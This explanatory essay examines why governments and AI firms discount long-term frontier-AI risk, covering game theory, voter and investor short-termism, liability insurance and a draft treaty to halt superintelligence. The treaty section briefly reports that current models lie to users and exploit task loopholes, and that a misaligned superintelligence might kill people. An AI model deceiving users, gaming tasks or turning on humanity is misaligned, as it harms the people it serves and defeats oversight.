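# Why states and AI firms discount long-term risks, and whether binding international agreements on frontier AI can correct it

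## Basic ideas about discounting, frontier AI and binding agreements

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time, together with the work of building its successors. Several people who lead that work say it could end in catastrophe, yet they and their governments are pressing ahead with it quickly. Scholars and critics explain this in at least four ways: decision makers give too little weight to the future, they do not really believe the warnings, the harm would fall mostly on other people, or each expects a rival to continue regardless. A binding agreement, which creates legal obligations between states, addresses some of these causes far better than others.

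As of December 2026, the frontier AI firms are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. The commentary *America First* calls China "the only other country with a serious AI sector". China's best models are some months behind the American ones.

### Warnings and speed

Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. But the essay also says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because Pachocki sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers were meanwhile running more experiments per head than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

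Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes that estimate alongside US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, also recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

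In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The statement's title, "Pacing the Frontier", introduced the term "pacing" to the debate, meaning deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

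Critics find this less puzzling. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the race to slow down. To Vima reports that David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic's leaders of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that they want rules that suit their own firm. The charge could be right about the motive without making the danger any smaller. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), which is a strange thing for a company to publicize.

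### Discounting and the value of holding back

To discount a future gain or loss is to give it less weight than the same gain or loss today. The discount rate is the percentage by which a decision maker reduces that weight for each year of waiting:

A loss of $100 thirty years away counts as $74 today at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, and as $23 at 5 per cent.

Some discounting makes sense because money available now can earn a return. It becomes short-termism when decision makers give future effects less weight than their own stated goals, or the interests of the people they serve, would justify.

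The rate is only one part of the calculation that a firm or government faces when it considers restraint. A short formula brings the parts together:

> Value of holding back = (reduction in the probability of disaster that the decision maker expects from its own restraint) × (share of the loss it bears) × (size of the loss) / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the disaster. "Holding back" means halting, slowing down or spending more on safety. A decision maker who reasons this way holds back only if the value exceeds what they would give up, which includes more than profit or a lead over rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so delay would also harm people waiting for cures. Because the terms are multiplied together, holding back can look worthless if just one of them is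 close to zero.

A high r does this when the loss is far off. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. In this model, a lower discount rate makes mutual restraint easier to sustain.

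Disbelief lowers the probability that people assign to a disaster. Someone who thinks the disaster nearly impossible sees almost no risk for restraint to reduce, however patient they are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, citing surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome. The paper adds that states act on the danger they perceive, whatever the true danger.

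The share of the loss matters because a company can lose no more than its own value, while a catastrophe would harm people who never bought its product or its shares. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only the profits they would lose in a disaster. They note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took any of society's loss into account.

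Rivals also matter, because the formula counts only the reduction in risk that a decision maker expects from its own restraint. If another developer will build the same dangerous system a few months later, stopping alone removes little of the danger. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar case in June 2026, when it declined to call for an immediate pause by one laboratory, arguing that this would merely change who leads the field. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same reasoning to states with a numerical example. Suppose that US leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China builds one if they do not, and that they rate Chinese military dominance as no better than the loss of control. The paper concludes that they will build it, although they know that it threatens human survival. The example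 does not assume that they are impatient or sceptical.

Disbelief and fear of rivals both reduce the same term of the formula, but they call for different remedies. Evidence about the danger may overcome disbelief. An agreement addresses the fear of rivals by tying each party's restraint to the others', so that restraint removes more of the risk. It does much less about a high discount rate, because a government that gives little weight to future losses has little reason to sign a burdensome treaty to prevent them, or to keep to it.

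### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

A race here is a contest in which each developer speeds up, or spends less on safety, because it fears a rival will get ahead. Whether rivals can escape the race depends on how they rank the possible outcomes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

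| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. A promise alone doesn't change this, because either side would still gain by defecting, which means breaking an agreement or staying out of it to profit from others' restraint. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty or, where the rivals meet repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation.

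The assurance game has a friendlier structure. Its other name, the stag hunt, comes from a story about hunters who can take a stag only together, while any one of them can leave the group and catch a hare. *The Manhattan Trap* applies it to superintelligence under the name "trust dilemma", with these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

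A now prefers to hold back if B does (10 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by being the only one to switch. To choose restraint, each side needs confidence that the other will too. An agreement that provides this confidence can be self-enforcing, which means that each party prefers to keep it even without a higher authority to compel it. Verification, or checking that the others are keeping the agreement, then serves mainly to reassure. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party always has a reason to cheat, so verification has to catch cheating and some punishment has to follow.

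Journalists tend to describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios does in the headline of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yet modest changes in belief turn this game into an assurance game. *Against racing to AGI* lowers the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, on the ground that haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, on the ground that a lead in AI may not bring lasting dominance. With these payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. If the payoff of racing alone falls any further, the result is an assurance game.

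Changes in the other direction produce a game with nothing to negotiate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which two players earn 2 each per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one. Leaving disaster aside, the players are better off racing together, a situation game theorists call deadlock. The paper calculates that mutual safety becomes the better course only when the risk that unsafe play builds up can exceed about 13 per cent. Leaders who think the danger is below some such threshold face no dilemma, so a treaty would offer them nothing they want.

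According to Roussel and colleagues, the game two states face depends on how much harm they fear from losing control, the winner's advantage, the gap between the states, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. When they fear little harm and are nearly level, both race. If they fear greater harm, an assurance game becomes possible, and if they fear very great harm, each pauses out of self-interest. The two states may also view the situation differently. For example, one with a long lead may prefer to pause while the one behind it sees a chance to overtake.

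Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern for firms. Only racing is stable when risk is low, both racing and pacing are stable when it is intermediate, and pacing but not racing is stable when it is high. Calling the situation a "prisoner's dilemma" is therefore a claim about what particular leaders believe, and it needs evidence.

### Safety as a global public good

The two tables have only two players, but most of the people an AI disaster would harm live in countries without a frontier developer. Economists have a separate concept for that situation, the public good, which is something that no one can be excluded from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Ocean fish don't qualify because each catch leaves fewer for others, and satellite networks don't because their operators can exclude users. A stable climate meets both conditions worldwide, so it is a global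 public good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask whether AI safety is one too.

They mostly think it does. A developer that prevents a catastrophe pays for the precautions itself but protects everyone, including competitors who spent nothing. Each firm or state can therefore leave the expense to others and still be protected, which economists call free-riding, so total spending on safety falls short of what all of them would want. In the formula, this is the effect of each one bearing only a small share of the loss.

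AI is an awkward case for two reasons. The first is that safety methods often improve the product as well, so a state may guard them for the advantage they bring, even though sharing them would make everyone safer. Pachocki gives the example of training on human feedback, which came out of alignment research and was also key to the early AI assistants. The second reason is more hopeful. Blomquist and colleagues note that an actor with enough at stake and enough resources will sometimes supply a public good alone, whatever others contribute. *America First* asks whether the United States, as the only country able to build a frontier model, could similarly slow AI progress without waiting for anyone. That depends on how soon others would catch up, and Axios describes China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as closing the gap.

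### Declarations, commitments and treaties

People use "agreement" for instruments that differ greatly in how binding they are. A declaration states a shared view or aim. In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, governments recognised a danger but took on no duty to limit anything.

A voluntary commitment goes further, because the party making it says what it will do. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic can narrow or drop that promise on its own, and the promise does not bind its competitors. Amodei therefore asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Pachocki likewise wants the firms' own safety policies to become "widely mandated safety bars". A national law of that kind would bind the firms it covers, but other countries would have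 no right to insist on it.

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and the states that join must carry it out in good faith. It binds governments, which must then pass or apply domestic law to bind companies such as OpenAI. Binding obligations are weaker between states than within one, because no world police force enforces treaties and many treaties let members leave. A party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, can withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A legal duty makes a breach more damaging to a state's reputation and gives other states legal grounds to respond, but it doesn't make a breach impossible.

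No such treaty exists for frontier AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) describes international coordination as "nascent and non-binding". Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful slowdown are far from being met. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the company wants several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others have stopped.

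### Depth, participation and compliance

Scholars judge international agreements by their depth, participation and compliance. Depth is how far an agreement requires its members to depart from what they would have done without it. Participation is how many of the relevant states join, though for frontier AI, which states join matters more than how many. A treaty with 150 members would still leave out one of the most important countries if it lacked the United States or China. Compliance is how far the members do what they promised.

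Suppose that states agree to cap the compute, or processing power, that a developer may use to train a single model. If they set the cap above anything developers plan to use, every government can join and will comply, but AI development will go on as before. If they set it at half of what developers plan, the agreement is deep, meaning that it requires a large change in behavior, and a state gains far more by staying out or cheating. Deeper agreements therefore tend to reduce participation and compliance, unless they also change what defectors can expect. Full compliance is weak evidence of success unless we know how much the agreement demanded.

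## The view that elections and investors shorten the horizon

One explanation is that governments and firms neglect long-term risks mainly because of election and earnings schedules. A US president serves four years at a time, and a listed company reports its earnings every quarter. Leaders may care about the future as much as anyone, but voters and shareholders reward them for quicker results. If so, the solution is mainly to reform domestic institutions, and an international agreement is at most part of it.

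### Voters and disaster spending

The best-known evidence comes from floods, storms and earthquakes in the United States. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, with disaster damage and federal spending in 3,141 counties. They separated spending on relief, which pays for losses after a disaster, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and contingency planning. They compared each county with itself over time to see whether the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more.

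Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Voters did not measurably reward spending on preparedness. The federal government also spent far more on relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year from 1985 to 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness.

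Healy and Malhotra also estimated what the country was giving up. In their data, a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending reduced later damage by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, so the extra spending saved about $49.4 million and cost about $6.7 million:

> $49.4 million / $6.7 million = about $7.37 saved per dollar in a single election cycle

Adding the savings in later cycles brings the total to about $15 per dollar, if the interest rate is 4 per cent and defences lose 6 per cent of their value each year. Both savings figures are averages. The next project would probably save less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent work first.

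A high discount rate can hardly explain why anyone would pass up a return like that. Even if the whole $7.37 arrived eight years after the spending, it would be worth $1.71 today at a discount rate of 20 per cent a year. Healy and Malhotra looked for plain shortsightedness and found little sign of it. Spending in the last year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term.

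Voters rewarded money paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris. They may therefore fail to reward prevention partly because it is a public good, regardless of when its benefits arrive. These data aren't enough to test this, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals.

A disaster can change priorities for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 per cent of California's voters approved a bond to pay for flood defences, although most of the money was for a region where few of them lived. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents in late 2006 put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there ranked flood protection as their top concern, a steep drop even though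 the two polls asked slightly different questions. Support for AI regulation after a serious accident may fade too, so advocates would probably need to act fast.

Voters may value preparedness more than earlier research suggested. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators typically underestimate public support for preparedness. If so, politicians are misreading what voters want, and better information might help more than a new constitution. However, people who tell a pollster they favour flood defences may not vote for the party that built them.

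### Turnover in office

A government may also neglect the future because it expects someone else to be governing by then. *A positive theory of fiscal deficits and government debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) models parties that alternate in office and disagree about which public goods to buy. In the model, borrowing lets the party in power fund its own priorities now and leave the debt to whoever governs next.

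Suppose party A can borrow $100 million for military bases, and the next government must repay the loan by cutting its own programmes. A has a 40 per cent chance of re-election and places no value on anything party B would buy. Leaving interest aside, A gets $100 million of spending it wants and expects to lose only $40 million of such spending later. It therefore gains from borrowing even if it values future spending as much as present spending. A government certain of re-election would gain nothing from the same loan. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, debt is larger when the parties are more polarised and when the government is less likely to win again.

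The same reasoning applies to risk. A government that slows AI down loses growth and angers companies right away, while a later government may get the credit for a safer world. The comparison with debt is limited, though, because a former president can escape the national debt but not a global catastrophe. The argument also weakens as the danger gets closer, since a president who expects trouble within the current term can't leave it to a successor.

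### Distrust of long promises

In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) surveyed 1,067 US adults to test whether voters dislike long-term policies because they are impatient. They described a plan to rescue Social Security, the public pension system, by raising taxes and trimming benefits now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. They randomly varied whether the crisis that the plan would prevent was 5, 10 or 40 years away.

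On a scale from 0 to 1, support was about 0.10 lower when the benefits were 40 years away than when they were 5 years away, a moderate effect about as large as the difference associated with a college degree. Respondents also seemed indifferent to the rate of return. Holding it constant as the delay grew, instead of letting it fall from about 15 per cent a year to 2 per cent, made no detectable difference to the results, so respondents were not making the calculation described in economics textbooks.

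Trust in government mattered more. Among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, willingness to pay fell by about 18 points out of 100 when the benefits were 40 years away instead of 5. Among those with more confidence in government spending, the delay had no detectable effect.

That result needs some caution because Jacobs and Matthews tried three questions about trust in government, and only the one about waste produced the pattern, most clearly when they gave respondents no assurance that the plan would work. But the published version, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), used a second wave of interviews and similarly found that doubts about whether the policy would work, and whether politicians would stick to it, accounted for much of the discounting. It found little evidence of impatience. The survey experiment in *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*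 also found only a slight tendency to prefer more immediate rewards.

If distrust is the obstacle, governments can gain support by making promises harder to break. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) described follow-up studies in which Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment when the money would go into a trust fund with a fixed legal purpose. They were also much more willing to pay fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the work. In *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, Jacobs and Matthews (2017) developed this into a general theory of why support for public investment depends on the institutions that must deliver it.

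A binding AI agreement might persuade voters that the policies they make sacrifices for would outlast the next election. But it would also require them to trust foreign governments, which many presumably trust even less than their own.

### Present bias in groups

A group can make short-sighted decisions even when each member is perfectly consistent. Jackson and Yariv (2011) show this in *Collective Dynamic Choice* with two people, Constantine and Patience. Each has a discount factor, the fraction of a benefit's value that remains after a day's wait. Constantine's is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. They must choose together between 10 units of benefit each and 15 units each a day later, and they pick the option with the larger total discounted value.

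| Choice | 10 units on the earlier day | 15 units on the later day | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Today or tomorrow** | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 | Take 10 |
| **Tomorrow or the day after** | 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 | 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 | Wait for 15 |

On Monday, then, the pair plan to wait when Tuesday comes. On Tuesday the choice is now between today and tomorrow, so they drop the plan and take the 10 units. Neither person has changed their mind, because Constantine always wanted the earlier benefit and Patience the later one. Patience's view carries more weight in decisions about distant benefits because Constantine cares so little about them. As the date approaches, Constantine's view counts for more again.

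Economists use the term present bias for this pattern of planning to be patient later and then choosing impatiently when the time comes. Jackson and Yariv also prove a more general result. If the members of a group have different discount factors, any method of combining their preferences must be inconsistent over time, unless it follows one member alone or sometimes overrides a unanimous view. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports laboratory experiments in which people made such choices on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three-quarters of those choosing showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent.

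This matters for treaties because present bias calls for a different remedy from simple impatience. An impatient legislature does not want to limit AI now or later, whereas a present-biased one may sincerely vote for limits that start in two years and then postpone them when they come due. A present-biased legislature therefore has a reason to commit itself in advance, and a binding agreement is one way to do that. The commitment would be weak, though, if members could leave the agreement as easily as they can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

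Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the inconsistency isn't inevitable. Jackson and Yariv assume that the group ranks future plans in the same way on every date, but a group can keep to its plans if it changes its members' weights as time passes. In the example, the pair would give Patience a weight of 0.8 and Constantine 0.5 on the second day, and waiting would then win, as they had planned. Partners who signed a contract at the outset might accept such a rule, but an electorate seems unlikely to, since elections count each vote equally every time and new voters keep arriving. Millner and Heal acknowledge that fixed weights may be more realistic for decisions that pass from one generation to the next.

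### Managers and the share price

The corresponding complaint about companies is that investors watch current profits too closely. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers can be stuck giving up good projects to inflate this year's earnings, even when investors see through it. Many economists used to dismiss the complaint, arguing that investors aren't easily fooled, so a manager who did this would only push the share price down.

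In Stein's model, nobody can observe a firm's lasting earning power directly, so investors estimate it from reported earnings. A manager can raise this year's earnings by quietly giving up something worth more next year, for example by cutting client service or charging prices that drive customers away. Investors expect this and mark down every firm's earnings to correct for it. A manager who did not inflate earnings would face the same markdown, and the firm would look worse than it was. All managers therefore inflate earnings, and firms lose good investments without any gain, because investors have already corrected for it. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma.

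The model also gives the size of the sacrifice. Managers keep shifting earnings forward until an extra dollar today costs the firm this much next year:

> Cost next year of the last dollar shifted = (1 + r) / (1 − p) × (1 + p × a / r)

Here r is the yearly return that shareholders require, p is the share of their stock that managers sell at the current price, and a is the weight that investors put on this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. If, for illustration, r and p are both 10 per cent and a is 0.5, the answer is $1.83, so a manager turns down any hidden investment that yields less than 83 per cent a year. If managers sold no shares (p = 0), the answer would be $1.10, the efficient level.

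If a is only 0.05, the figure is $1.28. A start-up is roughly in this position, because its current earnings are a poor guide to its future. A money manager told Stein the analysts' joke about such firms: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." The pressure that Stein describes may therefore grow as AI firms such as Anthropic mature and go public. Safety spending would be exposed to it, because outsiders can't easily distinguish that spending from ordinary operating expenses.

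Managers admit to this behaviour. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), surveyed 401 US financial executives. To meet an earnings target, 80 per cent said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent said they would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss of value. To make earnings smoother, 78 per cent would give up some economic value. The survey did not measure how much value firms actually lose through these choices.

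### Are listed companies short-sighted in general?

Several scholars doubt that the losses are large. Steven Kaplan, in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), points out that critics have called US companies short-sighted since about 1980. If the critics were right, profits should have suffered long ago, but US corporate profits were near record highs when he wrote. Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015), studied about 2,000 campaigns by activist hedge funds, which critics often accuse of squeezing companies for quick gains. They found no decline in the companies' operating performance over the next five years.

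Short holding periods also don't prove that investors shorten firms' horizons. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader needn't wait for a new factory to pay off. The share price should rise once investors recognise that the factory is a good investment, and the trader can sell at a profit that week. This works better for a factory, which investors can see, than for the hidden investments in Stein's model.

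Share prices tend to rise when firms announce new investments, and some economists took this as proof that managers have no reason to hold back. Stein replied that if managers approve only exceptional projects, news of an approval is especially good, so prices would rise in a short-sighted economy too. He also warned that managers are least likely to cut the spending that is easiest to measure, such as plant and equipment. These arguments defend the theory, but they also weaken it by making it hard to refute.

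Mark Roe argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that critics blame the stock market's time horizon for harm that has another cause, which is that companies can leave other people to suffer it. A factory that pollutes a river may have patient owners. Managers do trim hidden investments to meet targets, but nobody has shown that listed firms as a whole neglect their own future.

### Remedies at home

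People who trace the problem to institutions want to change what those institutions reward. Tyler John and William MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), propose four reforms for governments:

- research institutes inside government that study long-term trends;
- assessments of how proposed laws would affect later generations;
- citizens' assemblies with a mandate to consider the future;
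- a legislative chamber that represents future generations.

The first two mainly supply information, which helps if officials have misjudged a danger but does little if they understand it and gain by ignoring it. A legislative chamber with real powers could change the incentives, but it would be much harder to create because today's politicians would have to give up some of their own power. People not yet born also can't vote out a representative who serves them badly.

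Longer terms in office would make leaders face more of the consequences of their decisions, but would give voters fewer chances to remove a bad government. Reforms that each look far-sighted may also conflict with each other. According to Cunha and Ornelas, a strict limit on government debt encourages parties to compromise on good policy when power changes hands often, but can make compromise unsustainable when it doesn't. They conclude that a society should restrict turnover or borrowing, but not both.

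For companies, the obvious reform is to make managers hold their shares for longer. In the numerical example above, lowering the fraction that managers sell from 10 to 2 per cent reduces the cost they will accept next year from $1.83 to $1.23 per dollar. Protection from hostile takeovers has a similar effect, though it may also protect managers who waste money. Neither reform makes a company count harm to outsiders, because even a manager who holds shares for thirty years is still serving shareholders.

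### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability deals with that harm by making companies pay for the damage they cause. But a firm worth $400 billion that causes $2 trillion of damage can pay for at most a fifth of it. Liability alone gives such a firm, which lawyers call judgment-proof, too little reason to be careful.

Compulsory insurance can restore some of that reason, and it also makes the firm pay this year for a loss that may be far off. Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion in insured damage. A premium that just covers the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the insurer charges less for safer designs, even a manager who cares only about current earnings has an incentive to adopt them now.

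Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else will pay for the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm despite this moral hazard. They can inspect their customers, fund safety research, make cover depend on safety standards and leave part of each loss with the customer. But insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

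Trout thinks frontier AI has unusual potential for this kind of private regulation, because firms are racing for market share and their founders tend to be overconfident. The market is unlikely to realise that potential on its own, so Trout recommends a narrow legal mandate. It would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a single mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It would also bar pure captives (insurers owned by the firm they cover). Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, but the company did not fund the research.

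A mutual is attractive because each developer would share the cost of the others' accidents and so would want them to be careful too. But premiums are hard to set when no comparable disaster has happened, and the public would still bear any loss beyond what the insurer could pay. If AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to make a claim, so insurance could discourage that outcome only indirectly, through the precautions it required against smaller disasters.

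### The rival abroad

None of these reforms binds a foreign government or laboratory. The United States could require any company that sells AI to Americans, including foreign firms, to carry insurance, but this would not cover a Chinese military programme or a foreign laboratory that sold only in its own country.

More patient leaders would find it easier to sustain an agreement, as Fudenberg and Koh's model implies for firms, and they would have less reason to weaken a treaty for the sake of the next election. But patience can also intensify a race, because a government that cares about 2060 cares which country will be dominant then. If it believes that superintelligence will decide this, it has more reason to build it first.

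China also fits the theory poorly. Its leaders face no competitive national elections, yet its developers are only months behind the American ones. Even if the US government no longer had to worry about voters, it would still need an answer to Bessent's objection that the Chinese won't pause.

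## The view that a treaty must halt the race to superintelligence

Advocates of a halt answer Bessent's objection by proposing a treaty that would stop the Chinese and the Americans together. They argue that superintelligence could kill everyone, that nobody yet knows how to build it safely, and that no firm or country can remove the danger by stopping alone. Short-term thinking plays little part in their argument.

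### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has made the most detailed case for this view. MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if AI surpasses humans this decade, according to its paper *The Problem* (2024). MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

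In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a treaty to halt the race to superintelligence and provide a complete draft. Developers train a model with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Nobody can set those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Developers have not solved much easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users or from finding loopholes in their tasks.

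Those failures show that today's methods are unreliable, but not that superintelligence would cause extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800 million lives.

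They also estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

A halt is therefore meant to increase the first term of the formula, the reduction in risk that a decision maker expects from its own restraint. Suppose leaders put the risk at 10 per cent and think that a six-month delay on their side alone would lower it by half a percentage point. A halt that held everywhere would lower it by nearly ten points, about twenty times as much.

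The other terms matter less on this view. Leaders would die along with everyone else, and the danger may be close, because MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. A loss two years away keeps 91 per cent of its weight at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, so even a fairly impatient government would want a halt if it believed MIRI.

However, leaders have to believe the danger is real before they will agree to a treaty, and a treaty can't supply that belief. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree, but they expect the political will to appear once leaders understand the danger.

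Advocates of a treaty don't want governments to wait for a disaster. "Governments need to act now to prohibit superintelligence," Miotti (2026) wrote in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Scher and colleagues argue for acting quickly because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will emerge, and once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones.

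### The public call for a prohibition

The idea has support well beyond MIRI. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public firmly supports going ahead and there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) also lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. The Future of Life Institute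 reported 134,015 signatures in a 2026 list of its open letters.

In March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeated the demand, with endorsements from organisations as different as the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America.

Neither text mentions a treaty. The signatories agreed that nobody should rush to build superintelligence, but that does not show how many of them would accept foreign inspectors or a ban on research.

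### Who would run the agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles. Under Article I, members promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone else develop it on their territory. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody could test for that ability safely, the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

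Article III gives control to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The Council acts only when both agree, and either can veto decisions by the technical body that tracks chips and reviews training. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Other countries could join the treaty and advise the Council, which might later admit some of them. Until then they would have no vote, even on amendments. France or India would be accepting rules that the United States and China could rewrite on their own. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special case because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

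### Limits on training and chips

Article IV limits the compute that developers may use to train a model. The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| **More than 10²⁴ FLOP** | Forbidden |
| **More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model** | Forbidden |
| **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP** | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
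| **Less than 10²² FLOP** | Allowed without approval |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the frontier. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, on more than ten times that much compute. People could keep using these models, but developers could not improve them much.

For training runs in the middle band, a developer would have to disclose its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. It could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

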